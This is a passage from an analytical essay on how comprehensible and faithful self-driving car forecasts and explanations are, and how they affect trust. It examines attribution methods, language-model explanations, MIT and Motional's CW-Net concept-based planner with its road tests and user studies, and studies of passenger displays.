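The next table lists the people who might need to understand the car, with a typical question for each and the score that engineers are most likely to report instead of an answer. The times are rough estimates, and those for people on the road come from the three-second street scene.

| Person | Question | Time available | Score engineers report | Test of comprehensibility |
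|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Why did the software expect that car to go straight? | Hours or days | minFDE, Brier-minFDE | Predict the forecast after a change to the scene |
| Safety driver | Is the car about to make a mistake? | Under 3 seconds | Miss rate | Predict the next action in clips with errors, against a deadline |
| Driver supervising a partly automated car | Do I need to brake now? | Under 3 seconds | Closed-loop driving score | The same test, with ordinary customers and a realistic workload |
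| Robotaxi passenger | Why did we slow down? | Seconds to minutes | Preference or trust ratings | Say what the car reacted to, and whether it would have slowed without it |
| Pedestrian or other driver | Will it let me go first? | 1 to 3 seconds | Displacement error for that person's path | Predict the car from outside, with no access to its screen |
| Crash investigator | Did the software consider a left turn? | Weeks or months | Average error over a benchmark | Reconstruct the forecast from the stored data |

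Lipton observes that most machine learning scores require only the model's predictions and the correct answers. These scores are easy to calculate for any model, but they don't depend on who reads the forecast or how long that person has to read it. For example, a miss rate of 5% stays the same whether an engineer has a week to study the forecasts or a safety driver has two seconds.

The scores still matter to these people. A safety driver has fewer mistakes to catch when the miss rate is low. But if she can't tell when the remaining mistakes are coming, a lower miss rate could make her job harder, because she would see fewer examples to learn from.

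### A clear forecast that is wrong

One of the simplest forecasts assumes that a car will keep going straight at constant speed. Suppose the software makes this forecast for the oncoming car in the street scene, but the driver brakes at 3 m/s² to turn into the driveway. After two seconds the car has travelled 14 m instead of the forecast 20 m, and nothing in the forecast indicated the turn.

By the definition used here, this forecast is still highly comprehensible. Anyone who knows the rule can say where the software predicts the oncoming car will be. If they also know that the planner brakes only when the forecast shows a conflict, they can correctly predict that the self-driving car will hold its speed. A safety driver who sees the other car's indicator flashing would know that the software does not use it, and could put her foot on the brake before the turn begins.

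A passenger who hasn't learned the rule might see the same straight line and conclude that the car has checked for a turn and ruled it out. The forecast is not comprehensible to her, because she can see the line clearly but would answer questions about the car wrongly.

### An accurate forecast that nobody can follow

Suppose instead that a neural network detects a two-degree movement of the oncoming car's front wheels, too small for a person to notice from 60 m away. It gives the left turn a probability of 0.9, the self-driving car brakes, and the oncoming car turns. The forecast was accurate and useful. But a safety driver without a display sees the car brake for no apparent reason. She might press the accelerator and undo a correct decision.

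A screen that showed the likely turn and the plan to brake would let the driver tell in time whether the car will brake. It would not help her predict what the car would do if a parked van hid the front wheels. An engineer could find that out by hiding the wheels in a simulator and running the software again. The same forecast may therefore be comprehensible to the engineer but only partly comprehensible to the driver.

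The driver would have the same difficulty even if the network had been right every time she had seen it. Lipton cites image-recognition networks that make mistakes after changes to a picture too small for a person to see. If a reflection similarly distorted the network's image of the wheels, the forecast could be wrong even though the road looked the same to her as it had whenever the car braked correctly.

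## Faithfulness: whether an explanation gives the car's real reasons

When the network in the last example detects the front wheels turning, a screen could explain the braking as "oncoming car turning left". The screen would show the same words if the network had wrongly predicted the turn because of a reflection.

An explanation is *faithful* to the extent that it gives the actual causes of the system's behaviour. Suppose a car brakes because its software has mistaken a shadow for a pedestrian. The explanation "braking for a pedestrian" is faithful, because the software braked for what it had classified as a pedestrian. It is also false, since nobody is there. If there is a van ahead, "braking for the van" would be plausible to a passenger but unfaithful, because the van had no effect on the car's speed.

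Engineers can test for faithfulness by changing the supposed cause and leaving everything else alone. If the explanation is faithful, the car should no longer brake when they delete the false pedestrian from the software's list of objects, but should brake as before when they delete the van instead. Passengers can't run these tests, so they can judge whether an explanation is plausible but have to take its faithfulness largely on trust.

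### Intention labels

An *intention label* names the manoeuvre that a forecast implies, such as "turning left" or "going straight". How faithful the label is depends on how the software produces it.

The simplest method is a rule that sorts the finished candidate paths by direction and adds up the probabilities for each direction. A designer could use it to turn six paths into "straight on 90%, left turn 10%". A label made this way can't contradict the forecast, but it only summarises the forecast without explaining what caused it.

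A developer could instead train a separate classifier to label the manoeuvre from the same view of the scene. The classifier might give going straight a probability of 0.7, while the probabilities of the candidate paths that go straight add up to 0.9. If the planner uses only the paths, the label doesn't affect the driving, even if it looks sensible.

In other designs, the model estimates the manoeuvre first and then works out paths for each one:

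$$p(\text{path}) = \sum_{m} p(m)\,p(\text{path}\mid m)$$

Here $m$ is a manoeuvre. If the model gives a left turn a probability of 0.1, and gives one particular early turn a probability of 0.4 among left turns, that path has an overall probability of 0.04. If an engineer raises the probability of a left turn to 0.5, the path's probability rises to 0.20. The forecast is calculated from the label's probability, so the label is faithful in a way that the classifier's label is not. But the label still doesn't explain why the model gave a left turn a probability of 0.1.

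### Attribution to road users

*Attribution* divides the responsibility for a decision among its possible causes. A self-driving car's display might, for example, highlight the oncoming car because it affects the plan most. The sensitivity that Ivanovic and Pavone used to weight forecast errors is a form of attribution, but it measures the effect on a general cost function. It would faithfully explain a particular car's plan only if that car's planner minimised the same function.

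A more direct method is to remove a road user from the software's input and run the planner again. In the street scene, the self-driving car might plan to slow from 10 m per second to 5. If it plans to stay at 10 m per second once the oncoming car is removed, the oncoming car accounts for the whole reduction.

This method can fail when either of two causes would be enough on its own. Suppose there is also a pedestrian at the kerb who might step out, and either the pedestrian or the oncoming car is enough to make the planner choose 5 m per second. Removing only one of them does not change the chosen speed, because the other is still there. Each therefore gets an attribution of zero, although the car would not have slowed if both had been absent.

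*Shapley values*, a method from game theory, deal with this by adding the road users to an empty scene in every possible order and averaging each one's contribution. The first one added reduces the car's speed by 5 m per second and the second by nothing, so each averages 2.5. These shares add up to the correct total, but a passenger told "half because of the pedestrian" could easily think the car would have slowed half as much without her, when it would have slowed exactly as much.

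Forecasting networks that use *attention* already compute a weight for how much information to take from each road user, so using these weights for attribution takes less computation than other methods. However, later layers can cancel or discard that information, so a large weight doesn't prove that the road user affected the forecast.

Even a correct attribution gives only part of the reason. It identifies the oncoming car as the cause but doesn't show that the planner was allowing for a left turn. A passenger who saw only the highlighted car might conclude, like the passenger in the previous section, that the self-driving car brakes for all oncoming traffic.

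### Reasoning from goals

People usually explain each other's driving by goals, for example "she's slowing down because she wants to turn into the driveway". Some forecasting methods, including the BIP-KM model that Srinivasan and colleagues tested, also start from a list of possible goals. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a goal $g$ after a movement $m$:

$$P(g\mid m) = \frac{P(m\mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'}P(m\mid g')\,P(g')}$$

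In the street scene, the software might start with a probability of 0.9 that the oncoming driver is going straight on and 0.1 that she is heading for the driveway. She then slows from 10 m per second to 7. If 5% of drivers going straight on would slow like this there, and 60% of those turning into the driveway, the probability of the driveway becomes

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.1}{0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 0.9} \approx 0.57$$

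If the software makes its forecast this way, the explanation "she is slowing as a driver heading for the driveway would" is faithful. An engineer can check every number in the forecast and work out that if the driver had not slowed like this, the probability would have fallen to about 0.04.

Goal-based software can explain a driver's behaviour only by the goals on its list. If a driver is slowing for a dog and the list contains only the road ahead and a driveway, the software will attribute the slowing to the driveway. That explanation is faithful because it gives the software's actual reason for its forecast, even though the reason is wrong about the driver. When a neural network makes the forecast and another program adds a goal afterwards, the goal may be right about the driver but have played no part in the forecast.

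### Explanations in language

The sentence "slowing down because the oncoming car may turn left into the driveway" combines an intention, an attribution and a goal. Language models write such sentences fluently whether or not they have information about the real cause.

Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026), in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, built a simulated car that explains itself when it can't do what its passenger asks. A neural network, trained by trial and error with rewards, controls the speed. It receives eight numbers, including the car's speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the colour of the next traffic light, and chooses one of seven speed changes between −3 and +3 metres per second. The passenger can ask for a fast ride, a comfortable ride or a stop. One language model interprets the request, a second checks whether the car's action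 conflicts with it, and a third writes an explanation if they conflict.

A language model explains the driving network's action after the network has chosen it. The explanation has no effect on the driving, and the language model has to infer a reason that fits the action.

In the simulation, an explanation could sound right without giving the network's real reason for stopping. To teach the network to stop smoothly, the researchers place an invisible vehicle of zero length at the stop line whenever the light is red or yellow, or when there is a pedestrian crossing, so the network can stop as it would behind any other vehicle. The network also receives the colour of the light, so it could learn to respond to the light, the invisible vehicle or both. If it responds only to the invisible vehicle, "slowing for the red light" would satisfy the passenger and match the road, but the network would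 not have used the light's colour. Researchers could test for this by turning the light green, leaving the invisible vehicle in place and checking whether the car still stops.

Other systems combine sensor data with reasoning in language and control a car in closed-loop tests. Braoui and colleagues give SimLingo and X-Driver, both from 2025, as examples. They note that researchers have validated both only in simulation, and that making them respond in real time is difficult.

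If a model writes out its reasoning before it chooses an action, the reasoning could influence the action, but the action may still depend on the camera images alone. To test this, researchers could collect 100 scenes in which the model writes that an oncoming car may turn left and then brakes. They would replace that sentence with "the road ahead is clear", leave the images unchanged and let the model continue. If the model still brakes in 98 scenes, the sentence had almost no influence. If it brakes in only 10, the sentence mattered a great deal, but the test has also revealed a different safety problem, because a false sentence can stop the car from braking.

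### How CW-Net chooses a plan

Another approach is to make the explanation a required step in reaching the decision. Researchers at MIT and the self-driving company Motional did this with CW-Net, short for "concept-wrapper network". They described it in a November 2024 preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, and published a later version in *Nature* in September 2026.

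CW-Net explains the car's own plan and does not explain its forecasts of other people. The researchers started with an existing planner, a neural network trained on 80 hours of expert human driving. It receives a list of objects from the perception module, along with the map and the route, and works in four steps:

1. A scene encoder turns this information into a list of numbers, $h$.
2. A trajectory generator proposes several candidate plans, $\tau_1$ to $\tau_k$.
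3. A second encoder, $E$, combines the scene with each plan, which gives a new list of numbers, $z_i$, for plan $i$.
4. A reward layer converts each $z_i$ into a single score for how closely the plan resembles human driving. The car follows the plan with the highest score.

A person can read the plans and the final scores, but the numbers in $z_i$ have no names. The researchers therefore removed the reward layer and put two new parts in its place. The first is a concept classifier, $C$, which turns $z_i$ into scores for named types of traffic scene, such as "approaching stopped vehicle", "close to another vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The second is a new reward layer, $R'$, which receives only those concept scores:

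$$r'_i = R'\big(C(E(h, \tau_i))\big)$$

The car follows the plan with the highest $r'_i$, and a screen shows the concept scores for that plan as percentages.

The researchers froze the generator and both encoders, so training did not change any of the numbers inside them. They trained the concept classifier on labelled scenes, and trained the new reward layer to choose the same plans as the original planner. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the training data contained 130 million examples, each with several labelled concepts.

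In closed-loop simulations, adding CW-Net changed the car's driving performance by less than 1% on every measure. This matters to developers, who would be reluctant to accept worse driving for a clearer display. Similar performance does not prove that the original planner used the same concepts, because two systems can choose the same plans for different reasons. CW-Net's explanations apply to the planner with the new parts installed.

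### Why the route through concepts matters

A language model that explains a finished decision has no effect on how the car drives. CW-Net's concept scores do affect it, and replacing them with random numbers would change which plans the car chooses. The new reward layer has no other source of information, so any difference between its scores for two plans must come from a difference in their concept scores. For this reason, a Motional engineer who worked on CW-Net describes its explanations as "causally faithful" in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026).

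This is a strong argument that the concept scores, taken together, cause the choice. The claim that a particular concept on the screen caused a particular stop needs more support, because a choice between plans is a comparison and the screen shows only the winner's scores. Here is an invented case in which the reward is the first concept score minus twice the second:

| Candidate plan | "Approaching stopped vehicle" | "Close to another vehicle" | Reward |
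|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 0.90 | 0.70 | −0.50 |
| Brake | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

A car brakes, and its screen shows "approaching stopped vehicle 90%" and "close to another vehicle 20%". The car chose braking over the best rejected plan because of the second concept. The first added 0.90 to both plans, so the car would still have braked if it had added nothing to either. A driver reading the screen, however, would naturally conclude that the car braked for a stopped vehicle. A display that compared the two plans would avoid this mistake, but it would give the driver twice as much to read.

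### What may escape the labels

The concept scores may also contain information beyond the concepts they are named for, which researchers call *leakage*. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) describe it as models using unintended information in the concepts they have learned. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) lists it among the main weaknesses of such models.

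Leakage is possible even when a score is trained to contain the information about its concept, because a score can convey more than a yes or no. For example, a classifier might give "approaching stopped vehicle" a score of 0.62 when the road is wet and 0.58 when it is dry. A driver would read both scores as "probably", but a reward layer could use the difference to choose a gentler plan on wet roads. The concept scores would still have caused the choice, but the driver could not learn from the concepts' names that the wet road mattered.

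Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage can make an explanation misleading. They also tested three remedies, none of which solved the problem completely. The first was to train the concepts without reference to the final task, so that training would not reward the classifier for passing on extra information. The second was to add unlabelled concepts to carry any other information the task needed. The third was concept whitening, which separates the concepts from one another inside the network. The paper tested general models rather than driving software, so its results show that leakage is a risk for CW-Net but not how much of it there is.

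CW-Net's results give some reason to suspect leakage. The preprint reports that the concept classifier had an average accuracy of 54%, a precision of 23% and a recall of 77%. If the last two figures held for a single concept, then for every 100 scenes that deserved the label, the classifier would find 77 and wrongly apply the label about 258 times. Yet the car drives almost exactly as well with the new reward layer, which receives only these scores, as it does with the original planner. Leakage would explain this, but so might the unchanged generator, which may offer mostly good plans. Engineers could test for leakage by rounding every concept score to 0 or 1 and measuring how much worse the car drives, although rounding would also remove the classifier's real uncertainty.

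The low precision also makes the labels harder to interpret. If there is usually no stopped vehicle when the "approaching stopped vehicle" score is high, the score must respond to something else as well. The score may be a real cause of the car's braking, but its name may poorly describe what the network detected.

CW-Net also covers only one part of the process between the sensors and the steering. It can't explain why the generator failed to propose a plan or why perception missed a pedestrian, and it doesn't cover any later system that can override the planner.

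### Parked vehicles at a drop-off zone

The researchers installed CW-Net in a real self-driving car and tested it on a closed course or private lot. An experienced safety driver sat at the wheel, and a support engineer and a researcher rode along. The screen showed a map of detected objects, the planned path and the concept percentages. According to Tomov, the team used an earlier, experimental version of Motional's planner that had "notable gaps", so there were some failures for CW-Net to explain.

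In one test, the car repeatedly stopped just before a pedestrian pick-up and drop-off zone. The safety driver assumed the zone was the cause, but the screen showed a high percentage for "close to another vehicle", and there were parked vehicles nearby. The driver took over, moved the car farther from them and switched self-driving back on. The percentage fell and the car drove on.

This is good but not conclusive evidence against the driver's first idea. Moving the car also changed its position relative to the zone, so a cleaner test would have left the car in place and removed the parked vehicles. The researchers added some further support by comparing the concept score with the car's speed across all their tests. The relationship between the two accurately predicted when the car would stop and start in this test.

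According to the preprint, this test used a variant of CW-Net's architecture. The argument for faithfulness depends on the planner using only the concept scores to choose, so it applies to this test only if the variant's planner did the same.

### A traffic cone and a vehicle that wasn't there

At another location, the car reliably stopped beside a traffic cone, and the safety driver blamed the cone. But the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before the car stopped, even though no vehicle was in front of it.

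The team removed the cone and repeated the drive, and the car stopped in the same place. The concept score and the speed also followed nearly the same course in both drives. After aligning the timing of the two drives, the researchers measured a difference of 1.12 for the concept score and 1.6 for the speed, compared with an average of more than 200 for random events. Across all the tests, the car tended to slow down when the score for this concept rose above 50%.

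The car stopped even without the cone, so the cone was not the reason. The result is also consistent with the researchers' explanation that the planner had matched the scene to training scenes with stopped vehicles. If they are right, the car's explanation, "approaching stopped vehicle", was faithful to its reasoning but false about the road, as "braking for a pedestrian" would be if the car had mistaken a shadow for a pedestrian. Such an explanation helps an engineer find what the software got wrong, but it would mislead a passenger who took it as a fact about the road.

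Removing the cone did not test whether the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" caused the planner to stop. An engineer could test this by setting the concept's score to zero for every candidate plan and checking whether the planner still chose to stop. If it did, the concept would have been a sign of the problem and not its cause.

CW-Net also can't show why the scene resembled one with a stopped vehicle. The researchers acknowledge this and contrast CW-Net with PW-Net, their earlier system, which compared each situation with specific past examples. An engineer who saw the matching example might have spotted what the two scenes had in common, such as a wall or a bend in the road. The researchers suggest combining the two methods.

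### A safe stop for a cyclist the planner had ignored

In the last road test, the safety driver drove towards a cyclist and then switched on self-driving. The cyclist was stationary, swaying or crossing, depending on the run. The driver was told to hand over at whatever speed felt safe.

The car stopped for the cyclist every time, but the score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1% throughout. Anyone watching only from outside would have concluded that the car handled cyclists well. The driver gradually noticed the low score and became more careful. In the first round of tests, the driver took a running start from far back. In the second, the driver started from a standstill closer to the cyclist, so the car was moving more slowly when the software took over.

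The researchers later analysed the recordings and found that the perception module had detected the cyclist, but the planner's inputs had no suitable way to represent one. The planner therefore did not account for the cyclist and chose plans that would have led to a collision. The car stopped only because separate, rule-based safety systems overruled the planner, so the driver had been right to be cautious.

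Whether "the car stopped for the cyclist" is faithful therefore depends on which system it is meant to explain. It is a fair account of the car as a whole, because the backup reacted to the cyclist. It is a false account of the planner, which would have kept going. The following table compares it with the other explanations from the road tests:

| Explanation | Plausible to the driver? | True of the road? | The real cause? |
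|---|---|---|---|
| The car stopped for the drop-off zone | Yes | Yes, there was a zone | Probably not |
| The car stopped for the cone | Yes | Yes, there was a cone | No |
| The car stopped for a stopped vehicle | No | No | Probably, as a false detection |
| The car stopped for the cyclist | Yes | Yes, there was a cyclist | Yes for the backup, no for the planner |

The percentage on the screen didn't explain the stop, since CW-Net has no access to the backup, but it gave the driver a reason to doubt the obvious explanation. The percentage also had several possible meanings, and only the later analysis settled the matter. A score below 1% could have meant that perception had missed the cyclist, that the planner had no information about cyclists, or that the concept classifier had failed while the planner reacted to the cyclist through another concept, such as "close to another vehicle". The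 preprint suggests that there may have been too few training scenes with cyclists.

In that third case, the driver's extra caution would have been unnecessary, but a slow start matters little compared with the safety of a cyclist in the road. If low scores often appeared when the planner had no fault, though, drivers would probably learn to ignore them.

### What the user studies measured

Results from one safety driver in three situations can show that an explanation may help, but not how often it does. The researchers therefore ran online studies, and the preprint and the published paper report different studies.

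In the preprint's study, 120 people followed re-creations of the three road tests. One group received CW-Net's explanation of each event, and the other received a generic message so that both had something extra to read. Everyone then rated how strongly they agreed with the driver's mistaken first idea, for example that the car had stopped because of the cone. The average rating was 3.37 in the CW-Net group and 5.46 in the other group, a large difference (about 1.6 standard deviations) that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

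People who saw CW-Net's explanations were much less likely to wrongly blame the traffic cone. But this doesn't show that the explanations were faithful, because an invented reason might have had the same effect. If the screen had shown "close to cyclist" beside the cone, participants would probably also have been less likely to blame the cone. The evidence that CW-Net's reason was better than the driver's comes from the road tests. The study also didn't test simulatability, because participants didn't have to predict what the car would do next.

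The published work comes closer to that test. According to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, one online study included nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts. A separate study of situation awareness analysed 99 people who had passed attention checks. It compared CW-Net's concepts with information about speed and steering. This is a tougher comparison than a generic message, because a change in speed or steering is a clue to what the car will do next. The researchers report that the explanations improved people's predictions of the car's behaviour, including surprising events in the 99-person study. MIT News calls the improvement significant, but neither account gives its size, so it is unclear whether people went from guessing to being mostly right or gained only a few percentage points.

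The recordings in the 99-person study came from public roads, and The Rundown reports that a person was driving the car. The concepts therefore did not cause the recorded movements. If participants were predicting how the recorded car would move, their success shows that the concepts were informative about the traffic and what a driver would do in it. That would be useful in a display, but it is not evidence that CW-Net gives the planner's real reasons. Testing faithfulness would require recordings of the planner driving, ideally including mistakes that a human driver would not make.

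According to The Rundown, the researchers describe CW-Net on their project page as a proof of concept, tested with one type of planner in a limited set of situations. CW-Net might need a different design to work with a planner that does not score a list of candidate plans. Drivers also needed time to interpret the percentages, so a correct warning could come too late to act on. No study has shown that CW-Net reduces crashes.

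## Trust: what passengers gain and lose when forecasts are shown

The safety driver who noticed CW-Net's low score for cyclists could respond by approaching more slowly. A robotaxi passenger can't control the car's speed, so understanding the car better mostly changes how safe she feels, whether she reads or watches the road, and whether she books another ride. Researchers usually discuss these effects in terms of trust.

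Several studies use Lee and See's (2004) definition of trust as an attitude. Someone who trusts an agent expects it to help them reach their goals in a situation that is uncertain and could go badly for them. *Reliance* is what the person then does, such as falling asleep in the back seat.

### More trust and appropriate trust

Trust is *appropriate* when a person's reliance on the car rises and falls with how reliable the car is in the situation. Many papers call this calibrated trust. It resembles a calibrated probability, except that a person's behaviour is matched to the facts. A person overtrusts the car when they rely on it more than its reliability justifies, and undertrusts it when they rely on it less.

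Suppose a partly automated car handles oncoming traffic correctly in 99% of encounters in ordinary daylight but only 70% when the sun is low. Its driver can leave each encounter to the car or brake herself. The last three columns give the share that she leaves to the car with no display and with two invented displays:

| | Car handles it correctly | No display | Display 1 | Display 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
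| Ordinary daylight | 99% | 85% | 98% | 95% |
| Low sun | 70% | 85% | 98% | 20% |

Display 1 makes her rely on the car more in both daylight and low sun, even though the car fails three times in ten in low sun. Display 2 makes her rely on it more in daylight and much less in low sun, as a safety engineer would want. But if half her encounters happen in each condition, her average reliance is 98% with Display 1 and only 57.5% with Display 2. A single question at the end of the drive about whether she trusted the car would probably favour Display 1.

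To measure appropriate trust, researchers therefore have to vary how reliable the car is and check whether people's reliance changes with it. Few studies of passenger displays have done this.

### The argument for showing forecasts

Lee and See advised designers to make automation understandable by showing its intermediate results, which in a self-driving car would include its forecasts. In *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust*, Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022) consider this the most relevant of Lee and See's recommendations for automated driving.

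The full argument is that seeing the forecasts helps a passenger better understand what the car is doing, which corrects her opinion of how good the car is and leads her to rely on it about as much as she should. In the street scene, if the passenger sees that the oncoming car might turn left, she knows why her own car is braking and doesn't mistake the braking for a fault.

A display can fail to get a passenger's attention, help her understand the scene, or increase her trust in the car. A passenger may not look at the screen, or may misread it. She may understand the scene fully and trust the car no more than before. Or she may trust the car because the screen looks impressive, without understanding what it shows.

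### From explanation to understanding and trust

Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou (2022), in *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*, tested the first two links together. They recruited 340 American drivers online and showed them six simulated drives of 30 to 45 seconds each. In each drive, the car did something puzzling for a good reason. For example, it stopped abruptly, and some seconds later a pedestrian crossed from behind a bus.

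One group saw no explanations. The others saw text, with or without a voice reading it aloud, at one of three levels based on Endsley's levels of situation awareness. Each level kept the earlier messages and added another. The researchers also paused each video and asked three questions about the scene, which gave a score out of 18 over the six drives. Compared with the group that had no explanations, the results were:

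| Explanation | Message added in the bus scene | Score on the questions | Trust | Mental load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | "Running pedestrian detected" | Higher | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Comprehension | "Pedestrian has an intention to cross the street" | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Projection | "90% risk of hitting a pedestrian" | Higher | No significant difference | No significant difference |

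The researchers call the middle level "comprehension", but a message about what a pedestrian intends to do is a simple forecast. So this is some evidence that adding a forecast to a detection raises trust. Adding the forecast also raised mental load, perhaps because participants worked harder to interpret the scene.

The results support the link from explanation to understanding, since all three levels of explanation helped people answer questions about the scene. They give weaker support for the link from understanding to trust. Understanding did not differ significantly between the three levels, yet only the middle one raised trust above that of the group with no explanations. The differences in trust between levels were also small, accounting for about 3% of the variation.

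Avetisyan and colleagues suggest that the risk figure was redundant because people could already work out the danger from the pedestrian's intention. Another possible explanation is that people find it alarming when a car announces a 90% risk of hitting someone. Participants were also less satisfied with this much text unless a voice read it aloud.

The car never made a real mistake in these videos, so higher trust was reasonable. But the study can't show whether the same messages would have raised trust in a car that was about to hit the pedestrian.

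An earlier driving study by Koo and colleagues (2015) shows why trust and safety need to be measured separately. Some drivers heard what the car was doing ("the car is braking"), some heard why ("obstacle ahead"), and some heard both. According to the 2022 paper by Colley and colleagues, drivers trusted the car most when they heard only the reason, but drove most safely when they heard both messages. Choosing a message by trust ratings alone would therefore have led to less safe driving. Avetisyan and colleagues add that hearing both messages also imposed the greatest mental load.

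### Detections, forecasts and plans shown separately

A display can show what the car has detected, what it forecasts and what it plans, and these may affect passengers differently. The 2022 study by Colley and colleagues separated them. They filmed a drive through the busy centre of Ulm, in Germany, and added graphics as if they appeared on the windscreen:

- *Detections* coloured pedestrians and cyclists red, vehicles blue and signposts yellow.
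- *Forecasts* put a circle above each pedestrian and cyclist (dark blue for crossing, light blue for staying on the pavement, yellow for unclear) and a row of arrows in front of each vehicle. The arrows changed from blue to pink as the forecast became less certain.
- The *plan* was a similar row of arrows in front of the car itself.

Software produced the detections and the pedestrian forecasts, with some mistakes and flickering, and the researchers drew the vehicle paths by hand. The 216 participants were all American, with an average age of 26. Each saw one of eight combinations of graphics, one of which was a plain video with none. The researchers told them to imagine sitting in an automated car. The driving was the same in every version.

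Participants who saw forecasts rated their mental load at 12.4 on a scale from 1 to 20, compared with 9.9 for those who did not. They also found the view more cluttered (4.2 against 2.5 on a seven-point scale). Neither the forecasts nor the car's plan made people feel that they understood the car better or knew what it would do next.

The forecasts also lowered people's opinion of the car. People who saw them rated its ability to recognise pedestrians 4.5 out of 7, compared with 5.7 among those who did not. The first group also rated its steering slightly lower, although the steering was identical. The researchers suggest a halo effect, in which a poor impression of one ability spreads to others.

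Showing the plan lowered trust from 3.54 to 3.11 on a five-point scale, which may be partly because a planned path is hard to interpret by itself. Participants were less sure why the car behaved as it did when they saw the plan without the detections, and more sure when they saw both. For example, arrows that bend to the left make more sense if the viewer can see that the car has detected the van on the right.

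Colley and colleagues argue that people who saw the plain video trusted the car too much, and that the graphics lowered their trust to a better level. Participants had only moderate interest in automated cars and probably knew little about how they work, so they had little basis for trusting the car in the plain video. This is possible, but nobody measured how reliable the imagined car was. If it drove better than its flickering graphics made it seem, the same drop would have left people trusting it too little.

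### The opposite result a year later

The same research group then repeated part of the test with better equipment. *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles on Trust* (Colley, Speidel and colleagues, 2023) reports two online studies. The second used recordings from a real prototype car with cameras, radar and lidar. A neural network forecast the other vehicles' movements over the next three seconds, and planning software computed a path for the car. A person drove the car and the researchers ran the software afterwards, so the planned path on the screen could differ slightly from the path the car took.

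The 238 participants watched almost seven minutes of driving that showed the car's plan, its forecasts for other vehicles, both or neither. This time, showing the plan raised trust from 3.41 to 3.71. It also made people slightly more confident that they knew what the car would do next (5.1 versus 4.9 out of 7).

| | 2022 study, 216 people | 2023 study, 238 people |
|---|---|---|
| **Showing the car's own plan** | | |
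| Trust | Lower (3.54 to 3.11) | Higher (3.41 to 3.71) |
| Perceived safety | Depended on what else was on the screen | No significant effect |
| Mental load | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| **Showing forecasts of others** | | |
| Trust | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Perceived safety | Depended on what else was on the screen | No significant effect |
| Mental load | Higher (9.9 to 12.4) | No significant effect |

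Forecasts of other road users had no significant overall effect on trust in either study. According to the abstract of the 2023 paper, these forecasts improved perceived safety, but the tests in the paper do not support this. The closest result, for the car's own plan, fell just short of significance.

Showing the plan lowered trust by about 0.4 standard deviations in the 2022 study and raised it by about 0.3 in the 2023 study. Both effects are a little uncertain, because they appeared only when the researchers compared everyone who saw the plan with everyone who did not. Neither study found a significant difference in trust between any two individual groups. With so many ratings compared, some of the significant results may also be due to chance.

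The studies also differed in ways that could explain the reversal. The 2022 video showed a crowded street with pedestrians crossing in front of the car, and its forecasts covered people as well as vehicles. The 2023 recordings came from a calmer town, had fewer things to label, and showed paths computed by working driving software. Passengers may be reassured by a line on a quiet road but may notice more possible dangers when they see arrows in a crowd.

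People's opinion of the driving also reversed. In 2023, those who saw forecasts rated the car's steering, braking and acceleration higher, although everyone again watched the same drive. Those who saw forecasts alone rated its steering 6.0 out of 7, and those who saw no graphics rated it 5.1. Graphics can therefore make the same driving look better or worse, which should worry a designer who wants trust to depend on how well the car drives.

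These results are easy to misreport. A 2026 paper by members of the same group cites the 2022 study for the finding that showing the plan increased trust, but that finding comes from the 2023 study.

### How people read uncertainty

A forecast becomes less certain the further ahead it reaches, and a display that hides this could encourage passengers to trust the car too much. The first study in the 2023 paper compared ways of showing this uncertainty. The researchers made a two-minute simulated city drive and drew the paths of the car and other vehicles as a single line, a pair of lines marking a vehicle's edges, or a widening cone. In some versions the paths changed from blue to red as certainty fell, in some they faded out, and in others they did both or neither. The researchers divided 280 participants into 13 groups, one for each of these 12 designs and one that saw no paths.

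No design had a significant effect on trust, perceived safety or mental load compared with the plain video. The researchers had scripted the traffic, so the simulated car forecast everything perfectly and participants never saw an uncertain forecast turn out wrong.

Participants rated the car as harder to understand when fading was used, and the single line scored best on one of the scales. One participant thought the pair of lines could be mistaken for headlights. Colley and colleagues conclude in their abstract that colour conveys uncertainty best, but they admit in the paper that no design clearly won and that they chose the coloured line partly because of earlier research.

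Nobody asked the participants to read a level of certainty from the screen. A better test would be to pause the video and ask them which of two cars the software had marked as less certain. Without this, it is unclear whether people read red as "uncertain" or as "dangerous".

There are signs that passengers confuse the two. In the 2022 study, red only distinguished people from vehicles and signs, but one participant liked it as a signal that the car was treating people as a risk. In the 2023 study of real recordings, a participant said the colours on the car's own path made them doubt whether it could drive. The red end meant only that the plan for a few seconds ahead might still change, which is true of any sensible plan.

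The coloured lines also left out the uncertainty that matters most in the street scene, which is whether the oncoming car will turn left. The network in the 2023 study computed six possible futures for each vehicle, but the researchers drew only the most probable one to avoid clutter. Passengers would see one line down the oncoming car's lane, perhaps becoming red towards its end to show that the software was unsure how far the car would travel.

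Other studies have displayed uncertainty about the automation as a whole instead of about each road user. The two best-known results, both from 2013, appear to conflict. According to Colley and colleagues' summary, trust rose when Beller, Heesen and Vollrath showed drivers a simple human-like symbol as the system reached its limits, but fell when Helldin and colleagues showed bars indicating how well the car could cope.

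But both displays helped people take over. Helldin's drivers took control sooner, and Beller's had more time left before a collision when they took over. Drivers in both studies used the information about when the car might fail, but their answers to the trust questions differed.

One possible reason is that a symbol shown only at the system's limits lets a driver relax when it is absent, which is most of the journey, while bars that are always on the screen keep reminding her that the car might not cope. Her overall trust could then fall even if she relied on the car at exactly the right moments. In the invented example of low sun, Display 2 lowers average reliance in the same way. Helldin's lower trust score is therefore not evidence that the display was worse, nor is Beller's higher score enough to prove that a display was better.

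The 2023 paper cites earlier work arguing that people in cars easily misinterpret uncertainty stated as a percentage.

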